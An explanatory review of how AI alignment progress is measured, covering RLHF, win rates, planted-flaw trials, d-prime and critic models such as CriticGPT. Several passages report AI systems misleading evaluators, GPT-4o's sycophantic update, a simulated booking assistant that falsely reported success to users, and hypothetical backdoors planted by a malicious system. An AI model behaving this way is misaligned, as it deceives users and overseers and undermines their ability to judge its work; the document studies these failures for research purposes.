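# Measuring progress in AI alignment: human trials, planted flaws, sandwiching and local metrics

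## What alignment research tries to measure, and why it is hard

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment method is any way of training or supervising a system to do this, such as training it on examples of good answers, or giving the people who check its work a second model that points out mistakes. Researchers who change a method need to know whether the change helped. They could count wins for a chess program, but when a system reviews a large code base or summarises a long legal file, often nobody can say for certain which of two answers is right. Finding out whether such a system has improved is itself a research problem.

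### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers take a language model that only continues whatever text it receives and train it on worked examples until it answers questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts with a single number how highly people would rate any answer. Third, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

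Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective that shares only its main title with Lambert's book, describes the procedure as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy preferences that may differ from person to person. The resulting score therefore estimates what raters would like, which is not always what is true or useful. It is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and Lambert warns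 that developers can over-optimize it.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers also train models directly on whether the answer is correct. Measurement is hardest for tasks that no program can check.

### Where human ratings fail

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (Leike et al., 2022) described a fundamental limitation of RLHF, which is that it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the system does. People can mostly do this for short everyday answers, but they are much worse at finding every flaw in a large code base or a scientific paper, and a model trained on their ratings might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

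Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, make the worry precise by separating three quantities: correctness, which careful experts without a time limit could establish at great expense; the approval of an individual evaluator with limited time; and the reward used in training, which is an inexpensive approximation of that approval. Because the reward imitates the judgments of hurried people, it inherits their weaknesses, and a model can gain both reward and approval without becoming more correct.

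Wen and colleagues reported this pattern in two experiments with small models. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0% before.

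Those figures are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result, because they made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In the LessWrong version, they add that they do not question the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The mechanism remains plausible, but this experiment does not show how large the effect is in ordinary training.

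### Scalable oversight and its premise

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably alone. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview by Daniel Filan, Leike described plain RLHF, in which people get no AI assistance, as the starting point. The next step is to add a critique model. One model writes code, another writes a comment on what is wrong with it, and a person decides whether the comment is right.

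All such schemes assume that evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that judging a piece of work takes less skill and effort than producing it. The standard example is finding bugs in code. In the February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explains that a programmer can confirm a bug quite easily if someone names the line and an input on which it goes wrong. Without such help, programmers overlook many bugs. Leike's 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* gives a counterexample from cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell whether a given block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

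The bug example concerns a flaw that somebody has already found, so it establishes less than it may seem to. Confirming ten reported bugs does not tell a reviewer whether there is an eleventh. The cryptography example matters because the hard cases for oversight are those in which a flaw has been hidden on purpose. Leike concedes in the same essay that work built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate. A malicious system could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers dare not run code because they suspect it is dangerous, rewriting it from scratch might even be easier than finding the flaw.

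Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, he reports that separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The reviews therefore provide real signal for very little effort, but less than the 77% suggests, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also shows only that reviewers respond to the same features of a paper, and those features could include a persuasive style.

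Filan raised a similar concern in the interview, that people who reward an assistant for critiques that sound good to them may end up with one that writes convincing but empty critiques, and then use it to train the next assistant. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and said it was a reason to build these systems and measure how strong the effect is. The premise gives researchers a reason to try assistance, but they can only find out whether a particular kind works by running an experiment.

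### Three demands on a test task

To find out whether a written critique or a chat with an AI assistant helps evaluators more, researchers need tasks on which to compare the two. In his February 2023 talk, Leike listed three criteria for such tasks. They should come from the real world, so that researchers learn something about actual use. They should be hard enough that people cannot judge the answers directly, since otherwise assistance has nothing to add. And they need some ground truth, meaning an answer that researchers trust enough to use in marking an evaluator's judgement right or wrong.

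A test task should be real, hard for people to check, and have a known answer. It is easy to meet two of these demands by giving up the third. Everyday factual questions are real and have known answers, but most people can check them without help. A puzzle that researchers construct can be very hard and have a known solution, but it may not resemble anything people ask of an AI system. A request to review a company's code base is real and hard, but it has no answer key, because the company would not need help if somebody could already reliably list all the bugs.

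The conflict has persisted since the models of 2023. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike, by then at the AI company Anthropic, reports that his colleagues spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks without crisp right answers and made little progress. Their best guess is that the tasks of this kind for which they have labels don't benefit from reasoning, which leaves the techniques little to improve. If so, this is the same problem again, because the tasks with known answers were not the ones where help matters. He also expects the situation to get worse once people can no longer follow what models do on many tasks. Improving a system would then feel like raising its score on a test that researchers can neither inspect nor fully trust.

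### Four instruments

Researchers work around the missing answer key mostly with methods borrowed from experimental science. An intervention is a change they make to learn its effect, such as a new training method or form of assistance. A control arm is a group in a trial that goes without the change, for comparison. Random assignment means using chance to decide which arm each person or task enters. If evaluators could choose their arm, the most diligent might pick the new tool, and researchers would mistake the effect of the evaluators' diligence for an effect of the tool.

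When Filan asked in 2023 why he was optimistic, Leike gave as one reason that researchers could already measure a lot of progress on alignment, and he listed four ways of doing it:

- Human evaluation after an intervention compares people's ratings of a system's answers with and without the change.
- A randomised trial with targeted perturbations compares how often evaluators with different kinds of assistance, or none, detect a flaw that the researchers planted in an answer.
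- A sandwiching experiment compares the judgements that non-experts reach when working with a more knowledgeable model against the judgements of experts.
- An automated score compares versions of a system by a number that software computes without asking a person each time; Leike's example rated machine-written explanations of what goes on inside a model.

Each method uses a different substitute for the missing answer key. Human evaluation uses raters' preferences, so it is subject to the weaknesses of hurried raters. When researchers plant a flaw, they can rely on the altered answer being worse than the original, even though the task is otherwise uncertain. Even here, Leike withdrew the term "ground truth" when Filan questioned it, because he thought nothing truly deserves the name and researchers can only become very confident. Sandwiching uses experts' answers, so it works only where there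 are experts to trust.

An automated score gives researchers only a proxy metric, with no answer key. Leike called his example a "local metric". It is imperfect, but it shows which small changes to the current system are improvements. He thought this was enough to let researchers try a change, check the score and try again.

### Measures for training and measures for validation

A test can be informative or nearly worthless depending on how developers use it. Leike told Filan that the field needs both training methods, which shape a system, and validation methods, which independently check whether the training worked. The reward model in RLHF is part of training. Developers keep validation measures out of training, so the system is never rewarded for passing them.

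The March 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an invented example to show why this matters. Suppose developers have many ideas for training an aligned system, and 10% of them work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. This holds if the developers train each system without using the test, discard any that fail, and start again with another randomly chosen idea.

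Now suppose that the developers penalise the system during training whenever it fails the test. Suppose also that for every misaligned system that fails, there is a very similar misaligned system that passes. Training will probably turn a misaligned system that fails into one that passes, so the developers learn almost nothing from a pass, and the chance that the system is aligned stays near 10%.

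The advantage depends on how often ideas work and how well the test separates aligned systems from misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, holding the test back raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Several readers objected to other parts of the setup. One noted that the ideas would not succeed or fail independently, since alignment might be easy enough that many work or hard enough that almost none do. The post also notes that real developers use earlier scores to choose their next idea instead of picking at random, which brings back some of the optimization pressure on the test. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that some proxies are more useful for training than for testing, while for others the reverse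 is true.

A measure kept out of training is not necessarily independent of the training signal. Developers might train a model against a reward model and then ask new evaluators to rate its answers. If the reward model learned from people who were fooled by confident, well-written errors, the new evaluators may be fooled by them too. Their ratings would then rise with the training reward whether or not the answers had become more correct.

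## Asking people which version of a model answers better

The most direct way to learn whether a change in training helped is to show people answers from the model before and after the change and ask which they prefer. OpenAI relied on such comparisons while developing InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Wen and colleagues note that companies also evaluate, train and advertise their models using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

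### From single choices to a win rate

Suppose a team wants to know whether extra worked examples make its model better. It trains a second version from the same starting model with the same settings, adding only the new examples. If the second version also trained for longer, the team couldn't tell which change made the difference. The team then gathers prompts it did not use in training, has each version answer every prompt, and shows raters the pairs of answers. It hides which version wrote which answer, because raters who expect the new one to be better might favour it.

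The team also needs to place the two answers in random order. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. If the new version's answer always appeared on the right, a similar bias could make the new version win even if the two versions were equally good.

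The win rate p is the share of comparisons that the new version wins, usually with a tie counting as half a win:

p = (wins + ½ × ties) / n

Here n is the number of comparisons. If the new version wins 560 out of 1,000 and there are no ties, its win rate is 56%. Another sample of prompts and raters would give a slightly different figure, so the team also calculates a 95% interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

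The square root comes to 0.0157, which gives a margin of about 3.1 percentage points and an interval from about 53% to 59%. The interval excludes 50%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same win rate in only 250 comparisons, the interval would run from 49.8% to 62.2%, which includes 50%, so the two versions might well be equally popular. The formula treats all comparisons as independent, so the interval is too narrow if a few raters or prompts supply many of them.

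Researchers often convert win rates to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For a win rate of 56%, p / (1 − p) is 1.27, its base-10 logarithm is 0.105, and the Elo difference is about 42 points. The ends of the interval correspond to about 20 and 64 points. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

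The conversion lets researchers put many models on one scale, though it adds no information when they compare only two. If A leads B by 42 points and B leads C by 42, the scale implies that A leads C by 84 and should win about 62% of their comparisons. Real raters may not be this consistent. They might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, but prefer C to A because C is friendlier.

### InstructGPT

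The best-known early use of this method on a general language model came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, a model that only continued text, and called the result InstructGPT. They trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

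OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and ScaleAI to write example answers and compare outputs. It selected them with a screening test, partly for their ability to spot potentially harmful text. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came mainly from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. Nearly half asked for open-ended writing, such as a short story, and about 12% were questions to be answered without a source text. For the final comparisons, the researchers used only prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

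Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the same-size GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt that put it into an instruction-following mode, the figure fell to 71 ± 4%. These win rates equal Elo leads of about 301 and 156 points, so on that scale a better prompt alone would have closed almost half of the gap. A win rate can look impressive because the opponent was set up badly. More strikingly, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large.

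Ouyang and colleagues suspected that prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. They also hired labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. The model had therefore not merely learned the original group's preferences, although both groups came from the same vendors.

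The original labellers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the new group 77.3 ± 1.3%. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that each labeller independently picks it 84% of the time. Two labellers would then agree on about 73% of pairs, and a model with the better answer on 60% of prompts would win only about 57% of comparisons. Random mistakes like these shrink a model's lead without reversing it. A bias that labellers share, such as a preference for long answers, can reverse the lead, and high agreement doesn't rule this out, because a shared bias also makes labellers agree.

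Separate tests showed weaknesses despite the high preference scores. On TruthfulQA, the small InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger versions improved. The models were no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes. They produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, about as much without that instruction, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text. RLHF also lowered scores on several standard language tests. Mixing some of the original training objective back in reduced these drops, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on some of the tests, including translation.

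The labellers' preferences may have caused one of the faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one does not know.

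OpenAI continued to rely on human preference while building ChatGPT. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that this measure let researchers adjust settings, change the mix of training data and compare training methods. He acknowledges that it missed unsafe responses, among other problems, and expects models to learn at some point to fool the people evaluating them.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

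Researchers can't tell from a win rate alone whether a model has learned to fool people, because a misleading answer counts as a win if it persuades the rater. Wen and colleagues therefore chose tasks with answer keys and measured how often people approved of answers separately from how often the answers were correct.

On the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people from Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. On the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each dataset, paid evaluators more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an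 answer came from the model before or after RLHF. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but evaluators approved more answers and judged them less accurately:

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
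| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it does not depend on how often each version was right. In the first setup, people did worse than chance after RLHF. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every setup, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the change. On the programs, evaluators spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not stopped trying.

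The programs show how this could happen. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate the evaluators in training, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. After RLHF, incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before RLHF they typically failed the first one. They were also more complex and contained fewer helper functions, which made them harder to check by reading. On the reading task, evaluators found the made-up evidence more convincing after RLHF. A model the researchers trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

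The bugs that Chandna and colleagues found in the training code affected the reading task most. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that in 86–88% of cases the text no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward model none of the story. The model being trained usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could do little except make the arguments more plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter.

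They then restored the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. Missing text was therefore not its only cause. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. About 30% of the programming prompts were also cut off, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

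The post *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf* includes a reply from the original researchers, who stand by their claim. They say that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. The point about evaluators reasonably describes people in a hurry. But the point about software is a weak defence of a study that presented its setup as standard practice, because a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would fix them.

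The dispute is about why these models became misleading. Nobody has challenged the finding that real people approved more of their answers while the answers got no more correct. This is enough to show that approval can rise without an improvement in correctness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tries to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

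The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI had run the model on its standard test sets, including those for behaviour, and a small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, whose job was to spend time with each new model, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

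OpenAI approved the update after looking at users' ratings and preferences, which resembled one of the signals used to train it. That signal was a newly added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Random assignment would not have fixed the evaluation, because it does not change what users' ratings measure.

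OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Developers can learn what each change does by testing it separately, but they still have to test the combination they plan to release.

On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the old version of the model, which took around 24 hours. In the post-mortem, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers test models and give feedback before a release. In an earlier public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too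 much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already demonstrated a more extreme version of the same problem in simulation. Researchers trained small models on approval from simulated users in four kinds of conversation, including therapy and ticket booking. The booking assistant, whose tool always failed, learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the models learned to behave harmfully with those users and normally with nearly everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly changed little, and in one environment the sycophancy score improved while behaviour got worse.

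Language models played the users and also judged the harm, so developers cannot use the experiment to estimate how many real people would reward such behaviour. But it does show that an average can hide harmful behaviour that affects only a few users. Suppose a new version is exactly as popular as the old one with 98% of users, while the remaining 2% always prefer its harmful answers. Its win rate would be 51%. A trial of 1,000 comparisons would be too small to distinguish this from a tie, and the change would count slightly in the new model's favour.

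### How stable the stated preferences are

All these methods assume that a recorded choice reflects a preference the rater actually holds. Wu tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice, using a method psychologists developed with photographs of faces. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness.

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on a following page, which usually showed the answer they had chosen. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a 95% interval from 86.2% to 94.2%. Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps. One person chose a good explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised a muddled alternative as specific and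 accurate when it was shown as their own choice.

The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary, because participants made their original choices with both answers in view, and the swap came afterwards, on a page without the other answer. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation still matched the person's original choice, which suggests that they remembered it and either did not notice the mismatch or did not mention it. In 21%, it matched the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. The interval also treats the 200 trials as independent, even though each person contributed four. The experiment does undermine the practice of asking raters for a written reason as proof that they chose carefully, since people can write a sensible reason for a choice they did not make.

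The data already contain many choices that other people would not make. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used Anthropic preference dataset on only 56.1% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators.

Wu tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the training data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points in the smaller of two models. But the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved once 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller model, or 33% in the larger. With half of the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring of many answers was no better than picking one at random, although the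 scores of the chosen answers kept rising with the number of candidates, much as they do in over-optimisation. Wu's reward models had at most 2 billion parameters, and bigger ones may tolerate more errors.

Mistakes did the most damage on pairs where neither answer was clearly ahead. People's choices are probably also least stable on these pairs, so errors in real data may do more harm than the same number of randomly placed errors.

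Wu also reviews other recent work that points to causes besides carelessness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in 2025 that simple changes in wording or display shifted annotators' preferences. The same year, Zhang and colleagues reported that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples for systematic reasons rather than because of random noise. Errors can also enter after people or models give their ratings. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

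### What a win rate establishes

If a team changes one thing, hides which version wrote each answer and collects enough comparisons, a win rate of 56% is good evidence that the change made the answers more appealing to those raters on those prompts. For everyday tasks that people can judge well, this is usually what developers want to know. They can repeat the comparison after every change, which is how OpenAI used it with InstructGPT.

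A 56% preference for the new version could mean that every rater chooses it 56% of the time, or that 56% of raters always choose it and 44% always choose the old one. The two cases look identical if each pair gets only one rating, as most did in the work on InstructGPT, and nobody examines the results rater by rater. They call for different decisions, because in the second case the update would make the model worse for almost half of its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality cannot suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

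Rare failures are even easier to miss. If raters see no dangerous answer in 1,000 independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, if each of those 500 million people asked one question a week, they would get 1.5 million dangerous answers weekly. A larger sample of ordinary comparisons would mostly produce more ordinary answers, so a team that cares about such failures has to use prompts chosen to provoke them.

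Developers also can't tell from a win rate whether raters recognised the better answer or were misled by the worse one. Adding raters won't help if they all make the same mistake. Researchers can find out by having people judge pairs of answers where the researchers already know which is worse.

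## Randomised trials with planted flaws

The surest way to get two answers, one worse than the other, is to copy an answer and damage the copy. In his February 2023 talk, Leike said this was the one idea he most wanted the audience to remember, and he credited it to William Saunders, who worked with him at OpenAI.

### How the trial works

1. Researchers take a prompt that somebody really sent to an AI system, together with the system's answer.
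2. A person or a model edits the answer to plant a flaw that is hard to notice, and writes down what the flaw is.
3. Chance decides whether an evaluator sees the original answer or the altered one, and whether the evaluator works alone or with assistance.
4. The evaluator decides whether the answer is flawed and, if so, says what is wrong with it.
5. The researchers compare how often the evaluators in each arm found the flaw, and how long they took.

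Each evaluator sees only one version, because anyone who saw both could find the flaw by comparing them. Editors could repair flaws instead of planting them, but Leike expects planting to be much easier.

The design meets all three demands on a test task. The prompt is real, a subtle flaw makes the answer hard to judge, and the researchers have an answer key, though it lists only the planted flaw. Suppose the original is a program with an unknown number of bugs. The researchers need to know only that the altered program has one more. If evaluators flag 40% of altered programs and 10% of originals, the extra 30 points must come from the planted bug, since random assignment gives both groups about the same natural bugs. Researchers loosely call all flags on the originals false alarms, even though some may be correct.

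The method depends on the edit making the answer worse. An editor can fail by changing something harmless or by breaking a line that already didn't work. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, Leike (2024) therefore describes the altered version only as "most likely" worse. He calls such edits "tampers" and suggests making them in records of an AI agent's actions as well as in written answers.

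### Detection, false alarms and d-prime

An assistant that points out possible problems will probably make people more willing to say that something is wrong. They will then catch more planted flaws even if they have become no better at telling good answers from bad ones. In this invented trial, half of the answers contain a planted flaw:

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers flagged (detection rate) | 40% | 60% |
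| Original answers flagged (false-alarm rate) | 10% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 67.5% |
| d-prime | 1.03 | 0.93 |

Judged by detection alone, the assistant is a great success. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered answers that evaluators flag and the share of originals that they leave alone:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

It rises by only 2.5 points, because the assisted evaluators also flagged many more originals. The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion. Suspicion varies along a bell curve for the originals and along a second curve of the same width, further to the right, for the altered answers. An evaluator flags whatever exceeds a personal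 threshold. The measure d-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d-prime = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the unassisted evaluators, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(10%) is −1.282, a difference of 1.03. For the assisted evaluators, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(25%) is −0.674, a difference of 0.93. On this measure, the assistant made people slightly worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones, and they caught more flaws only because they had lowered their threshold for calling an answer flawed.

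The formula also predicts that if the unassisted evaluators had lowered their threshold enough to flag 25% of originals, as the assisted group did, they would have caught about 64% of the planted flaws. The assisted group caught 60%, so telling people to be more suspicious could have worked better than giving them the assistant.

Balanced accuracy and d-prime disagree here because balanced accuracy measures the decisions people actually made, while d-prime estimates how much information they had, whatever threshold they chose. Balanced accuracy is more useful if each yes or no goes straight into training data. If a team wants to know whether an assistant is worth developing further, d-prime is more useful, because new instructions can easily move the threshold. D-prime assumes two equally wide bell curves, which researchers can check by asking evaluators how confident they are instead of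 only asking for a yes or no.

Neither d-prime nor balanced accuracy accounts for how rare flaws are outside the trial. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 real answers have a flaw like the planted ones. Unassisted evaluators would catch 20 of them and wrongly flag 95 good answers. Assisted evaluators would catch 30 and wrongly flag about 238. That is around 14 extra false alarms for each extra flaw caught, which may be worthwhile if the flaws are security holes but not if they are clumsy sentences. A team should therefore report both the share of flaws caught and the share of good answers wrongly flagged, and decide before the trial how it will weigh them. It also needs many judgements, since even with 1,000 answers in each of the four groups, the differences in d-prime and balanced accuracy here could both be due to chance.

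Asking evaluators to name the flaw removes some lucky guesses, because someone who flags everything will rarely name the right flaw. But someone who lists ten possible problems is more likely to include it than someone who lists two, so researchers still have to count the wrong complaints.

### The summarisation trial of 2022

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They trained a GPT-3-style model on critiques that people had written. The texts were stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. For the trial, the researchers chose longer texts than those used in training, hoping that assistance would make more of a difference.

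The researchers used three kinds of summary. Their best model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person then wrote a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to find. In one example, the honest summary reported that Israeli soldiers came in the winter of 1990 to take a girl's father, and the misleading one changed this to her mother. Evaluators judged each kind with and without assistance, which made six arms. Each question was given to six people, one per arm, who had not seen the text before. They wrote down as many different flaws as they could, with no time limit. Evaluators with assistance saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful they would be, and could adopt any of them with a click.

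Assisted evaluators found about 50% more flaws, and they found more in all three kinds of summary. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but evaluators also found more major and critical ones. They found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's summaries without assistance and 78% with it, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Evaluators shown eight ready-made complaints may accept some that are wrong, so the researchers used the misleading summaries as a check. The writers of these summaries recorded the flaw they intended, then looked for it in the other evaluators' lists. Assisted evaluators found it in 45 ± 5% of cases, compared with 27 ± 5% for unassisted evaluators. The margins are one standard error, so the 95% interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 4 to 32 points if the two figures are independent. The benefit is probably real, but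 its size is very uncertain.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each complaint was valid. They accepted 71% of complaints from assisted evaluators and 73% from unassisted ones, so the quality of the complaints hardly changed. With assistance, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones, calculated from the same figures, rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Without a set of flawless summaries, nobody can calculate d-prime to determine how much of the gain came from a lower threshold for complaining.

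Assistance did not slow people down. In an earlier version of the experiment, people without assistance took 6.27 minutes and found 0.74 flaws on average. With eight critiques they took 6.26 minutes and found 1.31.

Saunders and colleagues chose this task partly because they expected it to show an effect most easily. They had first tried a harder test, in which people compared two summaries and the researchers scored them against the combined opinion of five unassisted people. Critiques written by humans made individuals significantly more accurate. Critiques from the model brought a small improvement that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. The 2022 work therefore shows that a model's critiques helped people find flaws when that was their only task, but it does not establish whether the critiques helped people choose the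 better summary.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied computer code instead of summaries and used a much stronger critic model, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family. The code, mostly Python, came from ChatGPT's answers.

Contractors edited these answers to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the buggy code, and the researchers used their ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

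The planted bugs were very important for training. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed much more often when they had a description of a known bug to check against. Critics trained without the code containing planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

To evaluate the critics, raters saw four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They were given a description of the bug and marked on a seven-point scale whether each critique mentioned it. They also marked whether each critique missed other serious problems, included trivial complaints, or reported bugs that did not exist.

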